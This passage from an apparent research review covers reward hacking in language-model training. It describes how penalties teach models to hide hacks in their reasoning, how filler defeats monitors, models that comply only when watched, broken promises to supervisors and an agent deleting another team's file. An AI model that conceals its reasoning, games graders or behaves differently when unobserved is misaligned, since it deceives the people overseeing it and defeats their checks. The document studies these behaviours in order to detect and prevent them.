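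The researchers used the same 4-billion-parameter model in all three environments, and they understood the loophole in each. A larger model might find more varied hacks, and a developer who didn't know the loophole would have more trouble setting the monitor's threshold. For both additional environments, the researchers chose the probe's threshold using labelled examples of the same hack it was meant to prevent.

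### Better monitors or less reward for cheating

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that improving the monitor does not solve the underlying problem. The paper analyses agents that earn reward for completing a mission and lose it when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. If breaking a rule earns more reward on average after penalties, training can lead an agent to treat the rule as an obstacle rather than as evidence of what its developers want. More training can then make the agent better at evading the monitor, and so less safe.

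Baum expects separate training in safe behaviour to be an incomplete remedy, because an agent that can tell this training apart from ordinary tasks could learn to follow the rules only when it recognises the safety training. He extends the argument to motivated reasoning, in which a model reasons towards whatever conclusion earns the most reward. This can happen even when the reward does not depend on the reasoning itself.

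The coding experiments support the central part of this argument. Hacking was often the better strategy despite the penalties, and the judge became less accurate as training continued. But the experiments also suggest that the outcome depends on conditions, since better monitors and easier problems sometimes made honest work the better strategy over the whole run. Baum objects that this may not be good enough for highly capable agents, because a single undetected violation could cause major harm. We can't resolve that objection with a hacking rate averaged over ten short runs.

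The alternative is to reduce what an agent can gain by cheating. In Hochberg's model, concealment has no advantage if cheating earns nothing whether or not the monitor detects it, for example because the developer has fixed the loophole. Gans and Holden similarly conclude that when an agent can erase the evidence, larger punishments can't deter cheating, so developers must make cheating less rewarding or concealment harder. Both papers also suggest giving credit to an agent that stops honestly when it can't complete a task.

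OpenAI has adopted parts of both approaches, according to Hochberg. It does not change the reward for a response that its misalignment monitors flag, because a penalty could teach a model to conceal its behaviour. It is also expanding its task graders to judge how a model completed a task, and to reward the model for identifying a broken task or stopping safely. If those graders lower the reward for the misbehaviour they detect, they will create the same incentive to evade detection that OpenAI avoids with its monitors.

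## What training pressure does to the written reasoning

Unlike the coding model in the penalty experiments, most leading models now reason in writing before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes includes a stated intention to cheat. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that penalising flagged reasoning of this kind can hide a model's intent without ending the misconduct, as *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori and colleagues, 2026) reports.

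As a remedy, OpenAI proposed training only against monitors that can't see the reasoning. But Drori and colleagues show that penalising answers can also make hacks harder to see in the reasoning, an effect they call feedback spillover.

### How a penalty on the answer reaches the reasoning

Suppose a response earns a task reward, minus a penalty if a monitor flags the answer. Leaving aside the comparison with other responses to the same prompt, training changes the weights in proportion to

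(task reward − penalty) × (push on the reasoning + push on the answer)

where each push is the change that would make that part of the response more likely. The penalty multiplies the push on the reasoning even though the monitor never saw the reasoning.

Penalising only the answer can still change the reasoning, because the answer depends on the text before it. Suppose a model always copies a leaked solution and earns 1 point for it, but loses the point if its answer mentions the leak. The answer mentions the leak 80 percent of the time when the reasoning does, and 20 percent of the time when the reasoning doesn't. Reasoning that mentions the leak then earns 0.2 points on average, and reasoning that omits it earns 0.8. Training therefore favours reasoning that omits the leak, while the model keeps copying the solution.

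Spillover can also happen because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer. A model that learns not to mention the leak in its answers may stop mentioning it in its reasoning too.

Drori and colleagues propose a remedy for each mechanism. "Reward targeting" applies only the task reward to the reasoning. In the example, both kinds of reasoning would earn 1 point, so training would not push the model toward either. "Mind and face" uses one model to write the reasoning and another to write the answer. Each remedy alone leaves the other mechanism in place, but together they keep the penalty from ever changing the model that writes the reasoning.

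### Spillover in three tasks

The researchers tested this in three tasks, with ten runs of each method. To measure spillover, they also applied the answer monitor's check to the reasoning, but never used that result in training.

In the first task, Qwen3-8B had to solve a puzzle and submit its answer by running a script that checked it. The researchers chose the correct answer at random, so the only reliable way to succeed was to read it in the script. They penalised the word "verifier" in some runs and, in others, any mention of reading the checking code that an LLM judge recognised. Under both penalties, the model still submitted the right answer nearly every time, but its reasoning mentioned reading the script less often. The judge result is better evidence of concealment, because a model can avoid a single word and still describe what it is doing. The two remedies together removed the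 spillover entirely and kept the reward high.

In another task, Qwen3-4B answered questions whose correct answers were again random, and was given a hint that revealed the answer. A judge penalised answers that mentioned the hint. The model then mentioned the hint much less in its reasoning, although it must have used the hint to score well. Each of the two remedies kept the reasoning informative but lowered the reward, and using both together reduced the reward almost to zero. According to the paper's abstract, the remedies improve both monitoring and performance compared with regular training, but they avoided a loss of performance in only two of the three tasks.

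The remaining task was to factor the derivative of a polynomial. Training penalised answers that contained the derivative in fully expanded form, and that form disappeared from the reasoning of a 14-billion-parameter model too. With both remedies, most of it returned to the reasoning and the reward stayed the same. Drori and colleagues concede that this task shows changed reasoning, not concealment. The unwanted behaviour was writing out the expanded form, and the model had stopped doing that.

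The evidence for hidden hacking comes from two artificial tasks in which the model could succeed only by cheating. This design makes concealment easy to measure, but it doesn't show how often spillover would occur if the model could also succeed honestly.

### Concealment on unseen tasks

In 2026 another team tested whether a model penalised for revealing some hacks would also conceal others. They used Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with four kinds of multiple-choice question. Each prompt leaked some information, such as a grader's scores or the user's own opinion, and told the model to ignore it, but training rewarded answers that used it. Training also penalised revealing the hack, either in the reasoning or in a summary written after it. The team trained on three kinds of question at a time, along with 800 ordinary questions, then tested the model on the fourth kind and on medical questions from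 users with dangerous false beliefs.

When the penalty applied to the reasoning, the models hacked almost as often as they could on the training tasks, and a monitor flagged almost none of their reasoning. They also hacked on the unseen tasks, and the monitor again flagged almost none of it. Penalising only the summary produced the same pattern. On one medical question, the model feigned uncertainty about basic first aid in its reasoning before endorsing the user's harmful belief.

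The published graphs are the clearest examples from four runs, so they show that concealment can carry over to new tasks but not how often it does. The effect was also weaker when the team removed the formatting that had marked the leaked information in training. Without that formatting, the larger model's concealment carried over to two of the four unseen kinds of question.

### Silence without a penalty

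Models can also leave a hack out of their reasoning when nobody penalises anything. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open models on tasks where the reward contradicted the instructions. In one task, the models were told to keep a response within a word limit but were rewarded for exceeding it. In another, they were told to compare two responses that people had rated equally but were rewarded for preferring the one written by a Gemini model. In a third, they were told to write working code but were rewarded for code that passed some tests and failed others.

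By the end of training, the models hacked in 87 percent of their responses on average, compared with 5 percent for models trained on the correct reward. A monitor that read the task and the reasoning, but not the answer, flagged only 18 percent of the hacks. In the word-limit task, a model could reason about staying within the limit and then write three times that many words. Yan and Hewitt suggest that models mostly reason about what the prompt asks, while training separately changes what they do. A developer who finds no mention of hacking in the reasoning should therefore compare the result with a run that had no penalty before concluding that a penalty removed such mentions.

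Anyone who counted the words would notice the word-limit hack, so this experiment is a warning about relying on the reasoning alone. It doesn't show that the hacks were hard to detect by other means.

Yan and Hewitt also tried to make the reasoning more informative. They gave a language model a sample of responses with high and low rewards and asked it to guess what the reward favoured. They chose the guess that most improved an untrained model's score and included it in the training prompts. This raised their two measures of how well the monitor worked by 24 and 42 percentage points on average. With the new prompts, one model wrote, "We need to produce buggy solution". The method makes hacks easier to see, but the model is still rewarded for them.

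*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own answer. The stage uses neither a monitor nor labelled hacks, and it improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning had become less useful for that purpose, including one trained against a monitor. However, reasoning can be informative about an answer without revealing why the model chose it. If a model writes a plausible argument for a leaked answer, a reader can predict that answer and still miss the leak.

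### Hacks that need written reasoning

The main reason for optimism is that a model can't easily hide reasoning it needs to succeed. A language model does a fixed amount of computation to produce each token. If a problem needs a longer chain of steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and build on them. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that when a task requires written reasoning, a monitor should be able to follow it. When the task doesn't, the text may only justify an answer the model has already reached. Drori and colleagues accept this distinction and say that in their own examples, the model omits steps it didn't need to write.

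Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) makes a limited version of the argument for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company released to selected customers in April 2026. Anthropic does not trust the model's written reasoning to be complete, but it expects that if a topic is missing from the text, the model isn't doing sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about it. In one test, replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase did not reduce its ability to solve maths problems, which suggests that the model wasn't hiding useful information in the exact wording.

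A task can require written reasoning even when the hack within it doesn't. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical diagnosis. A model may have to convert laboratory values step by step, but can take the patient's age into account in a single step when it gives the answer. It then needs written reasoning to reach the diagnosis, but not to let age influence it.

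To measure such influences, they compare how often the model gives a particular answer with and without a detail in the prompt. The detail must have influenced at least this share of the answers given when it is present:

(rate with the detail − rate without it) / rate with the detail

If a model gives the right diagnosis 50 percent of the time when the prompt mentions the patient's sex and 40 percent when it doesn't, sex influenced at least a fifth of the right diagnoses in the first case. A monitor should find that influence in at least a fifth of the reasoning texts for those diagnoses.

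Bürger and colleagues counted the reasoning as necessary only if the model had less than a 1 percent chance of giving the answer without it. On a difficult diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of the correct answers that required reasoning, and a clinical detail influenced at least 24 percent, but the models almost never mentioned either influence in their reasoning. These were ordinary models solving harmless problems, so they weren't omitting the influences to hide a hack. The researchers expect monitoring to become reliable when the behaviour itself takes many consecutive steps of reasoning, except in models trained directly against a monitor.

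Many common reward hacks take very few steps. A model can copy a leaked answer, agree with a user or exceed a word limit without working anything out. Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite its tests without writing any reasoning. A hack is more likely to need written reasoning when each step depends on the last, as when an agent has to work out how an unfamiliar grader operates, find a flaw in it and plan several actions to exploit it. Even then, the model may need the reasoning only to discover the exploit, and may be able to repeat it without reasoning after training has rewarded it many times.

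The polynomial task shows that training can change which steps a model needs to write. Before training, the model did not use a method that avoids the expanded derivative, even when the prompt contained examples of that method. After training with the penalty, the model solved the problems without writing the expanded form. A developer who tests whether a hack needs written reasoning should therefore repeat the test on the trained model.

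### More capable models

Models may also come to need less written reasoning as they improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied this indirectly, by measuring how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning and how well it can change what its reasoning looks like when asked (controllability).

Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at solving problems without written reasoning, and some architecture changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase controllability. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) similarly concludes that improving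 text prediction makes models harder to monitor, and calls on all leading developers to publish how text prediction relates to the length of task their models can do without written reasoning.

The evidence on controllability is less consistent. OpenAI found earlier that models had surprisingly little control over their reasoning, and that this control declined with more training after the initial stage. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) found that the relationship between controllability and monitors' success across 12 models depended on the choice of tests. A rise in controllability is a reason to test the monitor again, but it doesn't prove that monitoring has become worse.

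For process constraints, models' ability to solve problems without writing out their reasoning is probably the more important change. If a model can work out a longer exploit silently, a developer can't rely on the written reasoning to reveal it, even if the developer never penalized that reasoning in any way.

### Accidental training on reasoning

Developers can train on a model's reasoning by mistake, even after deciding not to. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8 percent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering problems. Anthropic found the same problem in its training of two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6.

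In some cases the code that received the reasoning included preference models, which score how good a response seems, so the reasoning could have affected the score. That doesn't necessarily mean the model lost reward for admitting to a hack. Anthropic said it didn't know how much the error had changed the model's reasoning, but thought it plausible that the model had become better at keeping secrets. In SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a secret side task unnoticed, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3.8 percent of transcripts with long reasoning, up from about zero for earlier models. Mythos Preview was much more capable than those models, which could explain some of the increase.

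Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives further estimates of the share of episodes that exposed the reasoning and that Anthropic then used in training. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

| Model | Episodes affected |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

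The figure for Mythos Preview is lower than the 8 percent reported in April, perhaps because the August estimate leaves out episodes that Anthropic did not train on. The company said it had believed almost all such leaks were gone, but then found more. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic now thinks the leaks substantially damaged the monitoring of Mythos Preview's reasoning, though it saw no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful.

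Before the August report, the AI safety group Redwood Research had criticised Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. It pointed to a separate, much smaller error near the end of Opus 4.6's training. It also pointed to Claude Opus 4, whose reasoning had reached the graders too, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this. Redwood Research argued that such mistakes could be disastrous with more powerful models, but praised Anthropic for disclosing them and noted that the company's safety case did not rely heavily on reading the reasoning.

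Ordinary training may be a bigger problem than the accidents. One of Redwood Research's authors guesses that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, largely because of pressure from ordinary training. He thinks the models don't distinguish strongly between reasoning and answers, so training that improves the answers also changes the reasoning. This is close to the spillover through shared weights that Drori and colleagues describe, but nobody has measured how much it contributes in Anthropic's training. The effects could also carry over to later models, because Anthropic trains new models partly on transcripts from older ones, and some of its early models had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

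OpenAI later disclosed that it had accidentally let graders see the reasoning of some of its models during training. It found no clear reduction in how well monitors worked, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research mostly agreed with this analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The evidence from leading developers is therefore mixed, and accidentally exposing a small amount of reasoning to graders doesn't always do measurable damage.

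Checking whether graders can see the reasoning takes little work compared with repairing a trained model. Redwood Research suggests inspecting exactly what the graders receive in 100 random episodes. That sample will almost certainly reveal an error that exposes the reasoning in 8 percent of episodes, but has at most about a 1 percent chance of revealing one that affects one episode in 10,000. To find rare errors, developers can automatically change only the reasoning in many episodes and see whether the reward changes by more than its normal random variation. They can run this check on each training environment before using it, and again near the end of training, when Opus 4.6's smaller error occurred.

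## Testing whether hacking has stopped or changed form

Training can make a model's answers and written reasoning less revealing, so a developer can't conclude that hacking has stopped just because a monitor no longer flags it. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) tested how misleading a monitor's score can be after training. They trained Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on short programming problems. The reward depended mainly on one visible test per problem, and the usual hack was to hardcode that test's answer. Two hidden tests per problem, not used in training, checked whether the program worked.

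### The same low score with little or much hacking

Zhou and Tao used three monitors to penalise responses. Before training, all three passed the same check on 128 hacks and 128 working programs. Given a random hack and a random working program, the monitors rated the hack as more suspicious 73 to 78 percent of the time. An LLM judge did no better than chance, so the team did not train with it.

One monitor was a probe. The other two measured how early the model committed to its answer, since a model can hardcode a test immediately but should need time to work out a real solution. In the fuller version, the researchers cut the model's reasoning after 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90 percent of its length. At each cut, they made the model answer immediately four times and measured the share of answers with the same program as its full response. A weighted average of these shares gives a score from 0,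 when no early answer matches, to 1, when they all do. The other version takes less compute because it uses only the cut at 25 percent. Training penalised responses in which the model committed earlier than the average for their group.

| Penalty during training | Median early-commitment score at the end | Hacking rate in each run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 98.4% |
| Probe | 1 | 95.3%, 96.9%, 96.1% |
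| Early commitment, five cuts | 0 | 15.6%, 93.8%, 88.3% |
| Early commitment, one cut | 0 | 93.0%, 13.3%, 9.4% |

Neither the median nor the mean of an early-commitment score was a reliable guide to how much the model hacked. Every run trained on such a score ended with a median of zero, whether the model hacked in 9 percent of its responses or in 94 percent. Among the runs with a single cut, the one with the most hacking had the lowest mean (0.02, compared with 0.13 and 0.15).

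The models that hacked had learned to postpone their answers. In one run, all 128 sampled responses opened with the same remark about reading the test cases carefully, and 119 of the 120 hacks then hardcoded the visible test. This filler moved the answer past the early cuts without changing it. The training setup did little to discourage this. The penalty only compared responses within a group, so a model that delayed every answer equally was not penalized, and the format rules already required at least 40 words of reasoning.

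The probe failed because the training code read it at the wrong position. The team had validated it at the end of the program, but the training code read it after an added question about whether the model had responded truthfully and a fixed answer of "Yes". There, its score stayed at about one billionth throughout training, so the three runs were close to having no monitor. A developer could catch this mistake on the first day of training by checking that the monitor's scores vary as much as they did in validation.

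The study is good evidence that a low score can coexist with heavy hacking, but three runs per monitor can't show how often this happens. The KL penalty was also very weak, at 0.0001 per nat, and earlier work with a similar setup found that hacking and probe evasion were common at that strength. The results don't establish that penalising early commitment helped. If the probe runs count as unmonitored, hacking took over in all four unmonitored runs and in three of the six others, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

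### Which tests to run, and in what order

Developers need to know whether a constraint has prevented hacking, delayed it, replaced it with a different exploit or hidden it. It makes sense to start with tests that need only the trained model, then do extra training runs if the results look good.

Testing starts with counting what the model did, using a source that training never used. For a coding agent, this could be a log of every attempt to open the grader's files or change a test. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds the measure into its tasks by planting hacks that software can recognise without a human or an LLM judge. Such a count shows whether hacking has been prevented or only concealed, because rewording the answer doesn't change the log. It covers only the exploits that someone has planted or thought to log.

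Developers also have to avoid using the count to choose training settings. If a team tries twenty penalty strengths and keeps the one with the lowest count, it has started to optimise the count too, and needs a fresh measure for the final result. Asking the model whether it cheated is not an adequate substitute for that measure. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models didn't consistently admit to them and described them as wrong less than half the time. Some models may have misunderstood the rules.

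Hidden tests can reveal a replacement hack that nobody has thought of, since most programs that pass the visible tests without solving the problem will fail new ones. The most useful figure is the share of programs passing the visible tests that also pass the hidden ones, because it excludes attempts that failed outright. Zhou and Tao found that this share was 70 to 79 percent in the three runs where hacking had not taken over and at most 3.4 percent in the others. They used only two hidden tests, and they acknowledge that a program with enough hardcoded answers could pass both.

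Hidden tests can't detect a copied reference solution, because the copy would pass them. To detect copying, developers need a loophole-free evaluation, which removes the leaked solution and checks whether the model can still do the task. They can also keep the hint but make it wrong. If the model is right with the correct hint and wrong with the false one, it was relying on the hint, however plausible its reasoning. Developers can therefore tell whether training stopped a hack or only hid it, even when the hack leaves no trace in the text.

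A good score without the loophole doesn't prove that a model has stopped hacking, because a model that can do the task may still take the shortcut when it is available. Developers should therefore run the same tasks without the loophole to measure what the model can do honestly, and again with it to measure how often the model cheats anyway.

The remaining tests need more training runs. Changing the random seed shows whether a result is typical and gives rare exploits more chances to appear, but it can't by itself identify which of the four outcomes has happened. When Zhou and Tao changed only the seed between runs with the same monitor, the hacking rate moved from 16 to 94 percent. Three clean runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 63 percent (at 95 percent confidence), and ten with up to 26 percent.

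Comparing two methods takes at least four runs of each. Zhou and Tao point out that with three runs of each, even the most extreme result, in which one method always fails and the other never does, has a p-value of 0.1. With four runs of each, the same result has a p-value of 0.03.

Longer runs can show whether a constraint prevents hacking or only delays it. In one of Zhou and Tao's runs, hacking took over only at step 96 of 120, so the constraint would have looked successful at step 90. Confining updates to trusted directions gave a similar false impression in runs that stopped before about step 200. The length of a run can be judged against the time hacking takes to appear without the constraint. Hacking took over at step 54 in Zhou and Tao's unmonitored run, so a constraint that doubled this time would delay it until about step 108, and ruling out a fivefold delay would take 270 steps.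 The clean runs of 120 steps therefore rule out only delays of up to a little more than double, and Zhou and Tao don't claim that those runs would have stayed clean.

Developers also need to train the model without the constraint, because if it doesn't hack in the same number of steps, its good behaviour with the constraint is little evidence that the constraint works. The comparison can also show that a constraint isn't working. Hacking took over at steps 28, 49 and 58 in the probe runs and at step 54 without a monitor, so the probe had no obvious effect even on timing. Because a constraint may simply slow learning, developers should compare runs at equal levels of honest skill as well as at equal numbers of steps.

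### Hacks that leave plausible reasoning

To run every task with and without its loophole, researchers must know what the loophole is. Two detectors avoid this requirement by checking for signs that a model reached its answer by a shortcut. Wang, Joshi and colleagues proposed the first, TRACE, in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, the study that disguised correct answers as problem IDs. TRACE estimates how far a model must get through its reasoning before it can earn the reward.

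Like the early-commitment score, TRACE cuts the reasoning at several points and makes the model answer from each fragment. It then checks whether those answers would earn the reward, not whether they match the model's final answer. A model that copies a leaked answer might pass 90 percent of the time at each of five cuts, for an average of 0.9. A model that works the problem out might pass 0, 0, 20, 70 and 100 percent of the time, for an average of 0.38. A high average suggests that most of the reasoning was unnecessary, although easy problems could produce the same pattern.

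The other detector, called a gradient fingerprint, uses the model's internal computations. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) base the fingerprint on the weight change that would make a given response more likely. They expect copying a leaked answer and solving the problem to require different changes, even when the two responses read alike. In one of their examples, a model reached the leaked answer of 6 through reasoning that never mentioned the leak, but it answered 5 when the leak was absent.

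The method calculates this change only for small adapters in five layers, chosen because the model's representations change most there. It compresses each result into a short list of numbers, then sorts the responses into two clusters. An expert (a language model in the experiments) reads the 16 most typical responses in each cluster and decides which cluster contains the hacks. The method can then score any response by its distance from the two cluster centres.

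The table gives approximate F1 scores, which are high only when a detector finds most of the hacks and is usually right when it flags one. The logic questions were multiple-choice, so a model could hack by guessing. The LLM judge read the reasoning.

| Task | Gradient fingerprints | TRACE | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic questions | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Programming with a leaked hint | 80 | 60 | 10 |

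On maths problems with leaked answers, the fingerprints also detected hacking from the earliest checkpoints, when TRACE scored at most 53 and the judge at most 43. The labels for maths and programming came from replacing correct hints with wrong ones, which is a strong test. The labels for the logic questions came from GPT-5's assessment of the reasoning, so the logic result partly measures agreement with another judge.

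Fingerprints are better suited to watching a training run than to approving a finished model. Their accuracy fell once more than 90 percent of responses were hacks, because the clustering tends to produce groups of similar size. If that explanation is right, they should also be less accurate when hacks are very rare, which is what a developer most wants to confirm.

Wang, Pham and colleagues used the fingerprints to select responses for a further round of fine-tuning, which reduced hacking and improved performance on the real task. Repeatedly penalising a detector's score during training is riskier, as the experiments with judges and probes showed. TRACE relies on the same kind of truncation as the early-commitment scores, which models learned to defeat by adding filler. Penalising TRACE could plausibly fail in the same way. A developer who uses one of these detectors in training should evaluate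 the resulting model with a different method, preferably hidden tests or a log of actions.

### Following the task or following the grader

A model could pass all of these tests because it has learned what tests reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A coding model that automatically skips difficult tests is hacking even if it has no notion of a grader, while a reward-seeking model may do excellent work as long as it believes the grader rewards that.

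When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader. They couldn't just state the grader's preferences in the prompt, because models sometimes recognise this as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 noticed that the prompt set a grader against users, and sided with the users because it thought that was the right answer to the test.

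Instead, they fine-tuned two copies of each model on thousands of invented articles, memos and training manuals. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred one coding style and users who preferred another. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The measure of reward-seeking is then

rate of a style when the grader prefers it − rate of the same style when the grader opposes it

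Both sets of documents have to include a second party with the opposite preference. In early trials with only one party, a model told about the grader's taste could infer that users shared it and change its style to please them.

The team applied the method to four checkpoints from OpenAI's training of o3, a reasoning model, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models sided more with the grader as reinforcement learning continued. Their choices in conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. The trend was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

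A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish the task. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one. The 87 percent figure is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any of the invented documents. A test that showed this model keeping its promises would therefore have been weak evidence of what it would do under a different grader.

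The researchers tested the method by training models to please a known party and checking whether the measure identified that party. It did for all except a model trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader on three of four evaluations, perhaps because its training had been weak. They also measured two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. The average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one and from 2 to 15 in the other, so training that rewards hacking may also make a model more attentive to graders in general.

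These numbers don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, and the researchers caution that a model may be reward-seeking in coding tasks but not in conversation. This method would be most informative about a process constraint if it were used to compare the constrained model with one trained without the constraint. If the constrained model hacks less but is just as sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences, its good behaviour may depend on what it thinks the grader will penalise.

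### Behaviour that depends on being watched

Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *Training Natural Schemers*, studied a related problem, in which a model follows a rule only when it believes someone is watching. They first fine-tuned an open model, Kimi K2.6, to have four traits that ordinary training might plausibly produce: wanting to help as many people as possible over time, treating rules as means to an end, acting on realistic probabilities, and knowing how oversight works. None of the training examples showed the model behaving differently when unobserved.

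They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for following company rules that made it less helpful. Every training episode included a file stating that someone was monitoring the session, and the company's policy warned that a violation could stop the current deployment. The gap in the table is the compliance rate when monitored minus the rate when unmonitored, in percentage points.

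| Rule | Gap before reinforcement learning | Average gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend the paid plan, whatever the customer needs | 10 | 95 |
| Skip fixing code errors for users who don't pay | 1 | 61 |
| Send questions on sensitive topics to a weaker model | 18 | 43 |

The model was monitored whenever its behaviour could affect the reward, so always complying and complying only when watched earned the same score. The model's existing goals seem to have determined which it learned. Even before reinforcement learning, it sometimes reasoned that overcharging one charity might do less harm than losing the chance to help future users.

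The effect required the implanted traits. A control model without them showed no such dependence in two of the three tasks after the same reinforcement learning. In the third it showed some, but it reasoned about following the policy rather than about oversight. Training lasted only 20 steps, and the gap had begun to shrink in some runs. The result reproduced fully on one other model and partly on another, but not on the Nemotron models the researchers tried. The study therefore shows that reinforcement learning can strengthen a tendency the model already has, not that it normally creates one.

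The unwatched model was also more helpful to customers, so this was not reward hacking in the usual sense. But a ban on hacking can be ambiguous in the same way. If developers enforce the ban only in environments that look monitored, training does not reinforce obeying it elsewhere. They can check for this by running identical tasks with and without signs of monitoring. Varying the signs helps, because Mitrani Hadida and colleagues found that the behaviour carried over to differently named files, log entries and plain sentences in the prompt. A difference in behaviour does not prove that the model is acting strategically, because it may not have learned to apply the rule in unmonitored sessions. To distinguish these cases, the team used automatic classifiers to examine the model's written reasoning, but it has not yet validated them against human judgments.

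### What a low cheating rate can mean

Published cheating rates for the leading models now vary widely. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 percent, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent, and that the seven models with the lowest rates were all from OpenAI and Anthropic.

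Gray Swan's definition covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. Runs like this are good evidence because they record what agents did and the company keeps its test items private, but they can't show which part of a developer's training was responsible.

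Cheating rates also depend on test conditions. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6 percent of 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 percent, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models progressively stricter warnings against cheating on security challenges, and the cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. But the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test infrastructure, and four models cheated more under some of the warnings.

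A low rate of cheating by a single agent poorly predicts how often agents will cheat in a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 percent of agents cheated.

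If a developer's newest model cheats less than its predecessor under identical conditions, it may be more inclined to do tasks as intended, or it may be better at working out when a grader would object. For example, a model might never cheat when it recognises a test and cheat on 40 percent of tasks otherwise. If it recognises 75 percent of tests, its measured cheating rate is 10 percent. If a later version recognises 95 percent, the measured rate falls to 2 percent, although its behaviour outside tests hasn't changed.

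There is some evidence for the second explanation. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that an internal monitor detected awareness of grading in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Anthropic also found that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished between environments that were easier and harder to exploit, and that this distinction grew during training. However, the news site Forkast reports that when an OpenAI model tried to work out what one of Apollo's tests measured, it was completely wrong in about 70 percent of samples. If such a model guessed better, that alone would change its scores.

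Developers need comparisons that would give different results if a model had stopped hacking than if it had only learned to behave well whenever it expects grading. Better results on hidden tests can't distinguish the two, because either change would produce them.

| Comparison | If the model has really improved | If it has become better at guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Same tasks without signs of grading | Cheating stays low | Cheating rises |
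| Opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards | Behaviour changes little | Behaviour follows the grader |
| Audit of ordinary use, planned without the model's knowledge | Rate is similar to the tests | Rate is higher than in the tests |
| Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader | Behaviour changes little | Behaviour changes noticeably |

None of these comparisons is decisive on its own. Removing obvious signs of grading may leave subtler ones, and altering a model's internal representations can also disrupt honest work. The audit of ordinary use comes closest to measuring what developers care about, but it works only if the auditors can recognise hacks that the model has learned to disguise. Gray Swan's rates come only from tests, so they fit either explanation for the models at the top of its ranking. OpenAI and Anthropic are better placed to find out, because they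 have the earlier checkpoints, model weights and records of ordinary use that these comparisons require.

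## What to do when a hack survives

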